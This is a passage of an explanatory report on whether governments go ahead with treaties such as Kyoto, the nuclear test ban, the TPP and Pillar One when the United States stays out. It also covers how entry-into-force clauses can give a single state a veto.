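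Argentina came closest to following the United States out of the Paris Agreement. President Milei, an ally of Trump, recalled his delegation from the 2024 climate talks, and an official said the government was considering withdrawal. Argentina was still a party in January 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *US leaves Paris climate agreement again, despite being world's 2nd largest emitter* (2026). The news site Changemakr Asia reported that the draft trade agreement between the European Union and Mercosur, the South American trade bloc to which Argentina belongs, required each party to remain in the Paris Agreement. If Argentina left, the trade deal could be suspended in whole or in part. This gave Argentina a commercial reason to stay, though it does not prove why Milei did. Another large market can supply an incentive that the United States has withdrawn.

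Staying in the agreement also requires little effort, because each party sets its own national target and a government that has lost interest can do very little and remain a member. Membership is therefore weak evidence that governments are still willing to make sacrifices without the United States. The 2026 climate conference ended in deadlock on 22 November, which The News International's *COP31 Climate Talks* (2026) called the first breakdown of its kind since 2009. The European Union and island states opposed the hosts' draft in a dispute over whether the final text should mention phasing out fossil fuels. Reports of the dispute don't show that an American delegation would have produced a deal, but some governments missed American involvement. "We look to the US for leadership," the environment minister of the Marshall Islands said during the conference, according to *Absent officially,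 unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* (2026).

### The Law of the Sea: waiting for Washington or for better terms?

The Law of the Sea convention covers territorial waters, navigation, fishing zones and much else, but most industrial countries stayed out because of one part. Part XI of the 1982 text put deep seabed mining under a new International Seabed Authority, which could have required mining companies to sell technology to its own mining enterprise. The Authority would also have limited production, and a later conference could have changed the mining rules even for parties that objected.

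President Reagan refused to sign because of these provisions. Britain and West Germany also refused, while France and Japan signed but did not ratify. Several of these countries agreed with the United States in 1984 not to license mining in areas that overlapped one another's claims. Like GATT after Havana, this arrangement made it easier to stay outside the treaty.

Developing countries made nearly all of the sixty ratifications. Guyana deposited the last in November 1993, so the convention was due to take effect a year later with hardly any of the countries that could pay for seabed mining or carry it out. Coverage would clearly have been low, at least for Part XI, and this gave the convention's supporters a reason to compromise. In July 1994 the UN General Assembly adopted an agreement that overrode the disputed provisions. It removed compulsory technology transfer and the production limits,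 and let groups of countries with particular interests block decisions in the Authority's council.

Germany and Australia joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea within months of the 1994 agreement that revised its deep seabed mining rules. France and Japan joined in 1996, and Britain in 1997. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never approved it or the convention.

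It is unclear from the early accessions what these countries had been waiting for. Germany and Australia joined in October 1994, the same month President Clinton sent the convention to the Senate, and they may have expected the United States to follow. The later accessions are more informative because American ratification became much less likely after the elections that November, when Jesse Helms, an opponent of the convention, became chairman of the Senate committee responsible for treaties. France, Japan and Britain joined anyway. The United States was still a provisional member of the Authority then, but that membership ended in 1998, and it had still not ratified the convention when Canada joined in 2003 and Denmark in 2004.

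So better terms seem to have mattered more than American membership. But the industrial countries might not have won those terms without the United States. Its refusal added greatly to their bargaining power, and negotiators were still trying to bring it in. The 1994 agreement reserved a council seat for the United States if it joined, describing it as the country with the world's largest economy when the convention took effect. American objections helped to delay the convention's acceptance among rich countries by more than a decade, but those countries eventually joined without the United States.

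### Do the members have much to give up?

Perhaps governments go ahead without the United States mainly when a treaty requires little of them. A country that has no landmines and does not expect a war loses almost nothing by banning them. If most members are like that, a long list of ratifications is weak evidence that governments will accept burdensome limits that the strongest power refuses.

The landmine ban gives this objection some support. When Ukraine ratified in 2005, only China, Russia, the United States and Pakistan had larger stockpiles, according to Defense News' *Kyiv plans exit from anti-landmine treaty as mines litter Ukraine* (2025), and none of those four has joined. India, Israel, Myanmar, North Korea and Syria are also outside the treaty. *Landmine Monitor 2026*, an annual report by a campaign group, counted at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025 by mines and other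 explosives left from war. About half of them were in Myanmar and Syria, according to figures in Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel*. Some of these casualties come from old or unexploded weapons of other kinds, so the count does not show who is laying mines now, but much of the harm clearly occurs where the ban does not apply.

Ukraine is an exception, since it accepted the ban while holding the world's fifth-largest stockpile. The Criminal Court also has members with something at stake, such as Britain and France, which often send troops abroad. The court may also prosecute people from non-member countries for crimes committed on a member's territory. It could issue a warrant for Israel's prime minister over alleged crimes in Gaza because Palestine is a member, although Israel is not. A state's absence therefore reduces the court's coverage less than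 it would reduce a trade agreement's.

The High Seas Treaty's members include China and Japan, which have large maritime interests, but it has not yet required much of them. The body that will review proposals for protected areas did not exist when the treaty took effect. The Independent reported that the parties could approve the first such areas no earlier than their second conference. Governments that ratified in 2025 have not yet had to close a valuable fishing ground, and doing so will be a harder test of their willingness to go ahead without the United States.

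### Withdrawals along Russia's border

A government can also misjudge how much it is giving up. In 2025, five members of the landmine ban decided they were giving up too much, and all five cited the threat from Russia. Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia submitted their withdrawals on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025). These were the first withdrawals in the convention's history, and each took effect six months after it was submitted.

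Now that they are free to acquire mines, Poland intends to buy almost 15 million from domestic manufacturers, and Finland plans to begin producing one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

Ukraine also tried to leave. Roman Kostenko, a Ukrainian member of parliament, argued for leaving: "We cannot remain bound by restrictions when the enemy faces none." But the convention does not let a withdrawal take effect while the departing country is at war, so in July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the convention instead. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) argues that the suspension is unlawful, that Ukraine remains fully bound, and that Ukraine has since produced and used mines in violation of the ban.

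The six countries made these decisions because the danger of fighting Russia had grown, not just because Russia was outside the convention. Russia has never belonged to it, and all six joined knowing that. But Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and has laid mines there on a huge scale. A neighbour's refusal to join had put these governments at little disadvantage before the invasion, but afterwards they expected to face an enemy that could use a weapon they had given up.

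Even then, other governments in dangerous positions chose differently. Norway, which borders Russia and helped to create the convention, did not leave. Lebanon joined on 1 May 2026, during a conflict, although its neighbours Israel and Syria have not joined. According to Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026), the Lebanese government had for years cited the security situation as a reason not to join. Lebanon probably had less to give up than Poland, since it said in 2009 that it had never produced or exported these mines. It also has a great deal of contaminated land to clear.

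The United States played a smaller part in the withdrawals. It supplied Ukraine with antipersonnel mines in late 2024, which it might not have done as a member. But the governments that left were worried about Russia. American absence did not stop them from joining the ban and was not their stated reason for leaving it. For a security treaty, the absence of the most likely enemy may therefore matter most, even if another absent country is more powerful.

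The response from the remaining members was limited. By December 2025, at least 22 of the 166 members at the time had expressed deep concern. Several also formally objected to Ukraine's suspension. The convention did not collapse, but most of its members do not border a country that threatens to invade them.

### What the Havana Charter lacked

One hypothesis fits most of these cases. Governments go ahead without the United States when most of their gains depend on what they and the other members do, and when no alternative agreement that includes the United States offers them similar benefits.

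A country that bans landmines can clear its own fields whether or not the United States gives up its mines. A member of the International Criminal Court gets a court that can try crimes committed on its territory. Once the 1994 agreement had removed the terms that industrial countries disliked in the Law of the Sea Convention, they could secure agreed rules on navigation and fishing without American membership. The Havana Charter, by contrast, offered far less without access to the American market, and GATT already gave governments a good part of that access.

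The Paris Agreement fits less well, because every country's climate depends partly on American emissions, so the American withdrawals reduced what the others could expect to gain. They may have stayed because membership requires so little of them, in which case an undemanding treaty can survive an absence that would defeat a stricter one. The withdrawals from the landmine ban show that a further condition is needed, that members do not face a serious threat from a non-member that keeps what they have given up.

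Leadership may matter too. Austria, Canada, Norway and South Africa could advance the landmine ban because they had created it, while the Havana Charter had no comparable group of sponsors apart from the United States and Britain. But the effect of leadership is hard to separate from the rest of the hypothesis, since governments are more likely to lead when they expect to benefit without American help.

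The hypothesis also comes from a handful of treaties that are well known partly because they took effect. Proposed treaties that governments abandoned early because they saw no point in continuing without the United States are much less well known. A fair test would have to compare treaties chosen without regard to whether they succeeded.

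## Whether the treaty's own rules give one state a veto

Article 103 of the Havana Charter let other governments choose whether to go ahead without the United States, as did the clauses of the treaties that took effect without it. Some treaties remove that choice by giving one state a legal veto.

### Counting states, weighing them or naming them

If a treaty only needs a set number of ratifications to take effect, no single state has a veto as long as more states can join than the treaty requires. If every state on a list must ratify, each of them has a veto, however small it is. Some treaties also require the ratifying states to account for a minimum share of emissions, output or trade. Whether one state has a veto then depends on whether the others can reach that share without it, as it did for the tuna treaty.

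The treaty cannot take effect without the absent state if that state's share of the activity, *s*, is greater than 1 − *c*, where *c* is the share the clause requires. Otherwise, the other states have a share of 1 − *s* − *c* to spare, and any of them with a larger share than this gains a veto.

| Treaty | What the clause requires | Largest share | Who could block it alone at the outset |
|---|---|---|---|
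| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | 55 states, with 55% of industrial countries' 1990 carbon dioxide | United States, 36.1% | Nobody |
| Nuclear test ban (1996) | 44 named states | Not applicable | Any of the 44 |
| Trans-Pacific Partnership (2016) | Six signatories, with 85% of the group's 2013 output | United States, about 60% | United States, Japan |
| Pillar One tax convention (2023 draft) | 30 states, with 600 of 999 points | United States, 486 points | United States |

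### Kyoto: how an American exit made Russia indispensable

The weights for the Kyoto Protocol come from a table that the UNFCCC (1997), the United Nations climate body, published with the text. The table lists the 1990 carbon dioxide emissions of 34 industrial countries. The United States had 36.1 percent of the total, Russia 17.4, Japan 8.5 and Germany 7.4. No country could block the protocol alone, because that required more than 45 percent.

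President George W. Bush announced in March 2001 that the United States would not ratify the Kyoto Protocol. The remaining countries held 63.9 percent of the emissions counted toward its entry into force, 8.9 points above the 55 percent threshold. Without Russia, they could reach only 46.5 percent, so Russia now had a veto that it did not have when it signed. Japan's share was slightly too small to give it one. Australia, with 2.1 percent, then stayed out as well, which cut the margin to 6.8 points. At that margin, Japan and Germany could each have blocked the protocol too, but both had ratified by early June 2002.

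Enough states had ratified by May 2002, when Iceland became the 55th, according to Cliffipedia's *List of parties to the Kyoto Protocol*. By the end of 2003 nearly every other industrial country in the table had joined, but together they accounted for only about 44 percent of the emissions, which was below the treaty's threshold. Only Russia could make up the difference in one step.

The protocol only required Russia to keep its emissions at the 1990 level. They had fallen far below that when the Soviet economy collapsed, so Russia expected to have spare emission allowances to sell under the protocol. The United States would probably have been the largest buyer. Its exit therefore reduced what Russia could earn from the protocol, but also let Russia demand more in return for ratifying. The economic collapse did not reduce Russia's voting weight, because the clause used 1990 figures.

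Russia made use of this position. At the Marrakesh climate conference in November 2001, other governments nearly doubled the credit Russia could claim for carbon absorbed by its forests. The same conference settled the protocol's detailed rules, which the United Nations says led to the later ratifications. Russia still waited three years to ratify. In May 2004 the European Union agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Putin said the same day that Russia would speed up its work on Kyoto. Russia deposited its ratification in November, and the protocol entered into force on 16 February 2005.

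If the United States had ratified along with the European Union and Japan, the three would have accounted for nearly 69 percent of the emissions, and the protocol could have taken effect in 2002 without Russia. The American absence probably delayed it by about two and a half years. It also meant that the others had to make concessions to Russia for a ratification they would otherwise not have needed.

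Australia's refusal had less to do with the clause. John Howard, the prime minister, told parliament in June 2002 that ratifying would cost the country jobs while the United States and the developing countries had no obligations. Because he cited both, his statement does not show how much the US absence alone mattered. Australia's target allowed emissions 8 percent above the 1990 level, so it was not harsh, and Howard said the country would meet it anyway. Australia ratified after a change of government, while the United States was still outside the treaty. Kevin Rudd, who defeated Howard in the November 2007 election, signed the ratification on his first day in office.

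Governments raised the argument about absent emitters again when the first targets were due to expire in 2012. Japan refused to take a second target, arguing that the protocol covered only about a quarter of the world's emissions and did not limit those of the United States or China. Russia also refused. Canada announced its withdrawal in December 2011, and its environment minister, Peter Kent, said the protocol could not work without the two largest emitters. But Canada was also on course to miss its target by a wide margin, and withdrawal spared it the consequences. Canada had ratified in 2002 despite American absence, so the explanation sounds partly like an excuse. Australia, which had used the same argument about the first round, joined the second.

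No single state could block the amendment containing the new targets, because it needed acceptance by only three-quarters of the protocol's parties, whatever their emissions. Governments were still slow to accept it, and it took effect only on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period its targets covered.

### The nuclear test ban: 44 vetoes

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions, takes effect 180 days after 44 named countries have ratified it. These countries are the members of the Conference on Disarmament that had nuclear power or research reactors, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*.

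The list was meant to include India, Israel and Pakistan, which had nuclear programmes outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Britain, China and Russia did not want to give up testing for good unless the treaty also bound those three. India objected to being pressured in this way and blocked agreement in Geneva. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996. India's representative had already declared that her country would not sign, so from the start the treaty could not take effect without a government that had publicly refused to join.

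Thirty years later, 188 states have signed and 179 have ratified, according to the organisation that prepares for the treaty's entry into force (CTBTO, 2026). Nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing: those of China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Such a requirement is hard to meet even when each state is likely to ratify. If each of 44 states independently had a 95 percent chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would is about one in ten. In practice the decisions are not independent, and rivals such as India and Pakistan have reasons to refuse together.

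The United States signed in 1996, but the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, with 51 senators against and 48 in favour. It is hard to say how many of the other missing ratifications depend on the American decision. A commentary from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, relayed an analyst's expectation that China would probably ratify if the United States did, and that this would encourage other countries to follow. Egypt has a different condition. Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* reports that Egypt said at a 2025 conference that calls for entry into force were unviable unless every country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the nuclear powers disarmed. American ratification would remove one of the nine vetoes, but it would not satisfy either of Egypt's demands.

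Indonesia, also on the list, did at first tie its decision to Washington's. In June 2009 its foreign minister, Hassan Wirajuda, said that Indonesia would ratify once the United States had. President Obama had recently promised to seek the Senate's consent, so waiting might have seemed reasonable. But no vote followed, and in May 2010 Wirajuda's successor, Marty Natalegawa, announced that Indonesia would go ahead. It deposited its ratification in February 2012. The US State Department's *Status of CTBT Signatures and Ratification* (2012) put the number of listed countries that had ratified at 36 that April.

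A government can evidently stop waiting for another country even if nothing has changed there. Indonesia gave up very little by ratifying, though, because it had no nuclear weapons to test and its ratification could not bring the treaty into force. The same is true of Tonga, which in July 2026 became the 179th state to ratify. *Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle* (Persico, 2026) reports that Tonga's UN representative said the Pacific had "felt the pain of nuclear testing". That is a good reason to support a ban, regardless of when it takes effect. Britain and France are more impressive examples, because both have nuclear weapons and ratified in 1998, before the American vote.

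Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 and revoked its ratification in November 2023, citing the American failure to ratify, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Kommersant's article *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) describes the aim as bringing Russia's status into line with that of the United States. But the United States had stayed out for the whole 23 years since Russia ratified, so its absence cannot explain why Russia acted in 2023. The war in Ukraine and the collapse of relations with Washington explain the timing better. The American absence did give Russia a justification, because it could present the revocation as a move to equality.

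A treaty that never enters into force is easier to retreat from. If the test ban had been in force, Russia would have had to give six months' notice of withdrawal and explain which "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk, according to the terms quoted in the Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty CTBT* (2026). Instead, it passed a law revoking its ratification, which raised the number of required ratifications still missing from eight to nine.

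As of 2026, the treaty looks unlikely to enter into force soon. On 30 October 2025 President Trump said he intended to resume American nuclear testing to be on equal terms with Russia and China, which he accused of testing in secret. Both deny it. Russia also threatened to resume testing, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). When Tonga ratified, Russia's Foreign Ministry welcomed the news and blamed the United States for blocking the treaty for many years, although Russia is itself one of the nine states whose ratification is still needed.

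Still, the treaty has had some practical effect. The CTBTO counts ten nuclear tests since it opened for signature, compared with more than 2,000 in the previous five decades. Only North Korea has tested this century. The organisation credits the treaty for this, but the largest powers had begun to stop testing before 1996 and had computer models to replace some of the tests. The organisation has also built a working system for detecting explosions. However, the treaty's members still lack a legal ban on testing. In the final declaration of their 2025 conference, they warned that voluntary moratoria cannot replace one, according to CTBTO's *14th Article XIV Conference calls renewed action CTBT entry force*.

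### The Trans-Pacific Partnership: the others write a new clause

Twelve countries around the Pacific, including the United States and Japan, signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), a trade agreement, in February 2016. According to Global Affairs Canada's *Consolidated TPP Text*, it would take effect sixty days after all twelve had completed their domestic procedures. If not all of them had done so within two years, six would be enough, provided those six produced at least 85 percent of the group's 2013 output.

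Any country with more than 15 percent of the total therefore had a veto. The United States produced about 60 percent and Japan about 18. The negotiators knew this when they chose the figure. Inside Trade's *TPP Countries Move Toward Japanese Proposal On Entry Into Force* (August 2015) reported that the rule was Japan's idea and that the six would have to include both countries. Japan presumably did not want to open its protected farm markets unless it could count on better access to America's.

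The clause also discouraged delay, because once the TPP was in force without all twelve signatories, any that ratified late would need approval from the agreement's governing commission to join. But this only worked if the agreement took effect.

President Trump withdrew the American signature in January 2017. The other eleven signatories produced about 40 percent of the group's output, less than half of what the clause required, so the agreement could not enter into force even if all of them ratified it. Shinzo Abe, Japan's prime minister, had said two months earlier that the agreement would be meaningless without the United States. Japan nevertheless completed its ratification shortly before the withdrawal, and New Zealand ratified in May.

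Abe's government then helped lead the effort to save the agreement. The eleven wrote a short new treaty, the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership, rather than try to amend the TPP, which was not in force. The new treaty adopted most of the old text by reference but replaced the entry-into-force clause. The new clause required ratification by six signatories or half of them, whichever was smaller, and set no minimum share of economic output. The eleven signed the treaty in March 2018. Australia became the sixth to ratify that October, and the agreement took effect on 30 December.

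The eleven also suspended 22 provisions, many of which the United States had wanted and the others had accepted reluctantly. These included longer copyright terms and extra protection for the makers of certain medicines. Without access to the American market in return, these concessions were no longer worth making. Because the provisions were suspended rather than deleted, the parties could restore them if the United States rejoined.

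The veto clause thus delayed cooperation by about two years but did not prevent it. The eleven still had much to exchange among themselves. Unlike the signatories of the Havana Charter, they had no rival agreement that included the United States to fall back on. The looser clause had a drawback for the six that joined first. They applied the agreement for years without Chile and Brunei, which did not join until 2023. The old clause would also have allowed this, since neither country's output was large, but it would have guaranteed the first members access to the two biggest markets.

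### Pillar One: a points system built around the United States

In the most recent example, more than 140 governments tried to agree on how to tax large multinationals, in talks hosted by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. One part of the deal, Pillar One, would have let countries tax a portion of a company's profits if it had customers there, even if it had no offices there. It would have covered companies with revenues above €20 billion and profit margins above 10 percent.

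The OECD's draft *Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A of Pillar One* requires thirty ratifications from states that together hold at least 600 points. Each country's points reflect the share of affected companies headquartered there. The United States has 486, China 94, Hong Kong 88, France 56 and Britain 49, out of a total of 999 (because of rounding). All the other countries together have only 513 points without the United States, so the treaty cannot take effect unless it ratifies. No other country has a veto of its own, because the treaty can reach 600 points without countries holding up to 399, and no other country has even half that many.

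Once the threshold was met, the ratifying states would have held a meeting, similar to the one in the last part of Article 103, to decide whether and when to bring the convention into force. That decision would again have needed 600 points. Unlike most treaties, this one would also have ended if its largest member, the United States, had later withdrawn. Parties may withdraw after five years, and the convention terminates for all of them if a withdrawal leaves the others with fewer than 550 points. With the original points, an American withdrawal would have left 513.

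Negotiators had a practical reason for these rules. If a French tax office taxes part of an American company's profit, another country, usually the United States, has to give up revenue so that the company does not pay tax on the same profit twice. Without the United States, the other states would either tax companies twice or collect little. They would also have to abolish their digital services taxes, which fall on the local revenues of large technology companies, and finance ministers would not want to exchange a tax that already raised money for one that did not work. The draft lists nine such measures in eight countries, including France, India, Italy and the United Kingdom.

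The convention was in trouble before the United States left, so American absence is not the only reason it never opened for signature. Governments published the draft in October 2023 and missed a June 2024 deadline for a final agreement, according to Tax Foundation's *Global Tax Agreement*. International Tax Review's *Amount B reservations holding up pillar one agreement, OECD reveals* reported that a single member objected because of concerns about a companion set of rules. India also recorded objections to parts of the draft, including the five-year wait before a country could withdraw.

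The American withdrawal seems to have ended the attempt at a multilateral convention on Amount A. President Trump ended American participation by memorandum on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to Digital Policy Alert's *US implementation of OECD/G20 Inclusive Framework Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A*. In March 2026 a senior Treasury official, Rebecca Burch, said that Pillar One was not the framework for resuming talks, according to EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2026). The other governments did not write a version without the United States. They committed to a new "constructive dialogue" instead of trying to revive the convention, Miller & Chevalier's *TAX TAKE* (2026) reports. In May, EY (2026) expected an OECD report on the subject by the end of the year.

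The other half of the tax deal had no clause of this kind. Pillar Two sets a minimum corporate tax of 15 percent, and countries introduce it through their own laws, so there was no threshold for the United States to block. The first countries began applying it in 2024. The Trump administration rejected it too, but other countries preserved it by giving the United States special treatment. Bruegel's *Has global minimum tax survived Trump* (2026) argues that this treatment has given the country a competitive advantage. So a state with no legal veto may still get the terms changed.

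### Why negotiators accept a veto

These clauses are more sensible than their record suggests. If a treaty takes effect once a set number of states ratify it, a government that ratifies may take on burdensome obligations while its main competitor has none. A clause that requires a certain share or a list of states protects that government, because its obligations begin only when the states that matter have also accepted them. It can therefore ratify early at little risk. Japan completed its procedures for the TPP while American support was collapsing, and lost nothing by doing so.

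If a treaty can take effect without a powerful state, other governments may make their own ratification depend on that state joining. The Australian Parliament did this in 1948, when it made acceptance of the Havana Charter depend on Britain and the United States. Had the Charter itself required those two countries to join before it took effect, Australia could have deposited its acceptance at once. The Charter would still have failed, but we would know how many governments were willing to join if the United States did. The test ban treaty cannot take effect without all the nuclear powers, so its 179 ratifications show support for a ban that includes them, but not willingness to accept one without them.

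The risk that this protection lets one state block the treaty depends heavily on how high negotiators set the threshold. Kyoto's 55 percent threshold could barely be met without the largest emitter, the United States. At 65 percent, the American decision not to ratify would have kept the treaty from entering into force. The number of missing states also matters, because it affects how much others gain by persuading one of them to ratify. When Kyoto needed only Russia's ratification to enter into force, the European Union had a good reason to make Russia an offer. The test ban still needs nine countries to ratify, so a concession that won over Egypt would leave eight, and nobody has much reason to make one.

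The test ban also has no way to enter into force without every country on its list. Members hold regular conferences on speeding up ratification, but these cannot remove a country from the list. Commentators have suggested that willing states could apply the treaty provisionally among themselves. Drafters who want to keep the protection could instead make it expire after some years, when the states that had already ratified could vote to proceed with lower coverage. Pillar One had a similar provision, but its vote required the same 600 points.

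A legal veto applies only to the text that contains it. The eleven Pacific countries replaced their treaty within two years. The governments behind Pillar One could also have written a convention that needed no American points, but they did not. The Pacific countries still benefited from lower tariffs among themselves without the United States, whereas a reallocation of taxing rights was worth very little if it left out the home of nearly half the companies.

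## Whether joining still pays when one state stays out

Most treaties give no state a legal veto, so when a powerful state stays out, other governments can usually still choose whether to join. They have to judge what the treaty is worth without that state, which often depends on how many others they expect to join.

### Reasons to wait

If the state with the largest fishing fleet stays out of the tuna treaty, a government that joins limits its own fleet without getting a limit on the largest one in return. The Havana Charter had the same weakness without the United States.

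Some of the fishing may also move to the absent state. Shipowners can register their boats there, and its fleet can catch part of what the members leave in the sea. If a member gives up 1,000 tonnes of tuna and outsiders catch 400 of them, the stock gains only 600 tonnes. Even if no fishing moves, the members' cuts may help the stock too little to justify the lost catch.

Joining can also weaken a government's bargaining position. Once it has accepted a limit, it has less to offer the absent state for doing the same. European governments had this problem with tariffs in the 1920s. Many of their trade treaties contained a most-favoured-nation clause, which entitled each partner to the lowest tariff the other gave anyone. According to the League of Nations' *Commercial Policy in the Interwar Period* (1942), the United States claimed the benefit of tariff cuts that European countries negotiated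 with each other, but refused to negotiate cuts in its own high tariff. European governments became reluctant to make cuts that the United States would benefit from without making any in return.

### Reasons to join anyway

Some treaties benefit a member whatever the absent state does, as the landmine ban does for a country that wants to clear its fields. Governments sometimes claim this about trade too, but what they say about domestic benefits is weaker evidence than what they do when no other state is acting. The preamble to a 1927 convention against bans on imports and exports described such bans as "equally injurious to their own and to the general interest". A government that fully believed this could have abolished its own bans without a treaty, yet the preamble also called for simultaneous action. The League of Nations review concluded that nearly all governments accepted the benefits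 of open trade in theory and rejected them in practice.

Early members may also get to shape the rules, which gave governments a reason to join the High Seas Treaty before its first conference. But they can lose this advantage, as happened under the Law of the Sea convention. The developing countries that joined it first had to accept new mining terms designed to attract the rich countries that had stayed out.

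Members can also make staying out more expensive by giving one another trade preferences, but outsiders may have a legal right to the same treatment. In the Ouchy Convention of 1932, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands tried to cut tariffs among themselves. The plan required other countries to waive their most-favoured-nation rights, and the League of Nations review calls British opposition decisive.

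Finally, a government may join because it believes the banned practice is wrong, or because it does not want to be seen among the holdouts. The influence of such norms is hard to measure because many governments that appealed to principle, such as Tonga's on nuclear testing, had nothing to give up.

### Why voluntary treaties tend to stay small

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), by the economist Scott Barrett, models treaties that no third party can enforce. Such a treaty lasts only if each member prefers to stay in, given how the others would respond if it left. In both of the paper's models, these treaties can do little to improve on what governments would do anyway, at least when many countries share the resource.

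Suppose ten identical states can each make a cut that takes 3.5 units from the state making it and gives all ten states, including itself, 1 unit each. A state that cuts alone loses 2.5 units, but if all ten cut, each gains 6.5.

Suppose that some of them form a treaty, and that its members make the cut only if they gain from it as a group. With four members, each receives 4, pays 3.5 and gains 0.5. If one left, the other three would lose by continuing, so they would stop cutting and the one that left would lose its 0.5. Each member therefore stays. With five members, each gains 1.5, but a member would gain more by leaving, because it would still receive 4 from the remaining four and pay nothing.

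The treaty settles at four members. The total gain is 26 units, compared with 65 if everyone took part. Each of the six outsiders gains 4 units, while each member gains 0.5. Cheaper cuts can shrink the treaty and lower the total gain. If the cost falls from 3.5 to 2.5, three members are enough to gain from cutting, so the treaty shrinks to three.

In this example, four of the other states join despite one state's absence, although every government would rather be outside. This kind of free-riding better explains why few states join than why states wait to join.

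A clause requiring all ten states to ratify solves the problem only if governments believe that the others would give up after one refusal. Each state would then have to choose between a gain of 6.5 and nothing. But if one refuses, the remaining nine could write a new treaty, much as eleven Pacific countries did after the United States left the TPP, and gain 5.5 each. The state that refused would gain 9, so if it expects a new treaty, it does better by refusing.

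Governments also have to negotiate the threshold itself. *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries* finds, in a model with unequal countries, that requiring every country to take part would be efficient, but that a country with enough bargaining power may obtain a lower threshold, which lets it stay out and still benefit. Almost all environmental treaties require a minimum number of ratifications, according to *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015), but researchers know little about how well these requirements encourage cooperation in practice.

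### Ten states and one leader

Some treaties are easier to sustain because each government wants to join if enough others do, which economists call a coordination problem. The usual example is driving on the same side of the road, since nobody gains by switching alone. Barrett has argued that governments find voluntary cooperation hard but coordination relatively easy, according to Ruhr University Bochum's course slides on his work, *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021).

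In a hypothetical group of ten states, each will join only if the other members cover at least 50 percent of the activity. The largest state, the leader, stays out.

If the leader holds 50 percent and nine equal states share the rest, each of the nine holds about 5.6 percent. Even if the other eight join, each state knows they cover only 44.4 percent, so none of the nine will join, whatever it expects the others to do.

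If the leader holds 30 percent, each of the nine holds about 7.8 percent, and the other eight can cover 62.2 percent. All nine joining is then stable, because no member wants to leave. None joining is also stable, because a government that joined alone would find that the others covered nothing. A group needs at least eight members to keep them from leaving. In a group of eight, each member has seven others covering 54.4 percent. In a group of seven, the other six would cover only 46.7 percent, so each member would leave.

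More generally, if the leader's share is *s*, each of the nine can see at most 8/9 × (1 − *s*). This reaches 50 percent only if the leader holds no more than 43.75 percent. If the leader holds more than that and stays out, the treaty is worthless to the others by their own standard. If it holds less, whether the nine succeed depends on what they expect of one another.

The leader's membership would still help in the 30 percent case, because each of the other nine governments would then be willing to join once three of the other eight had, instead of seven. But if the leader stays out and the other nine don't join either, an observer might wrongly conclude that the treaty could never have worked without the leader.

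### When a clause makes joining safe

In the 30 percent case, a clause that binds no government until all nine have ratified removes the risk of ratifying first. Each government is bound only once the other eight cover 62.2 percent, which is more than it required.

A threshold based on shares can do the same if negotiators choose it carefully. At 50 percent, seven states could bring the treaty into force, and each would be bound with too few partners. A threshold of 60 percent requires eight states, which is enough. At 70 percent, all nine must ratify, so any one of them can hold up the rest, as Russia did with Kyoto. Above 70 percent, the nine cannot reach the threshold without the leader, which then has a legal veto.

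A clause can protect a government from joining with too few partners, but no clause helps the nine when the leader holds 50 percent, because the treaty is not worth joining even if all nine join.

Real governments also differ in what they require. Some care more about particular countries than about total coverage, and they can make their own ratification conditional on those countries joining, as Australia did by statute for the Havana Charter.

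### One condition: the British guarantee to France

After the First World War, France wanted protection against another German attack. On 28 June 1919, the day of the Treaty of Versailles, Britain and the United States each signed a treaty with France promising to come to its aid. The British treaty was to take effect only when the United States ratified the American one.

Parliament approved Britain's guarantee that summer. The US Senate never voted on the American guarantee, so the British promise lapsed without Britain having broken it. France was left without either guarantee, though it had dropped its demand to separate the Rhineland from Germany in return for them.

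Britain could legally have guaranteed France alone, but without American help it would have borne much more of the burden of a war with Germany. The condition may also have suited a government wary of a commitment on the continent. The treaty's wording does not show how much each reason mattered.

### Eleven sets of conditions: the convention of 1927

Governments used conditions far more widely in the trade convention of 1927, which was adopted at a League of Nations conference in Geneva. Members were to abolish bans and restrictions on imports and exports between them within six months, and not to introduce new ones. The convention allowed exceptions for purposes such as public health and security, and some governments also obtained exemptions for particular goods. The United States, for example, could still restrict exports of helium, and Sweden exports of scrap iron.

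The conference left the rules on entry into force to a later meeting. That November, a minister told Parliament that the British government would not recommend ratification until it knew those rules (Hansard, 1927). In July 1928 the governments decided that the convention would need eighteen ratifications by 30 September 1929 to enter into force. Each government could also make its own ratification conditional on ratification by other countries, chosen from a list of fourteen.

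According to the agreement's text, printed in HM Stationery Office's *International Convention for the abolition of Import and Export Prohibitions and Restrictions* (1930), negotiators drew up the list mainly by looking at which countries' interests depended on one another. They left out some countries because they had no important restrictions, and expected them to ratify anyway.

The United States was on the list. Because Congress had only a short session in 1928–29, the negotiators agreed that the convention could take effect with seventeen ratifications if the American one was late. Any country that had made its own ratification conditional on the American one could object. The United States ratified on time and without conditions, as did Britain, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Portugal and Sweden.

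Eleven other countries attached conditions, which a British minister listed for Parliament on 9 July 1930, according to Hansard (1930).

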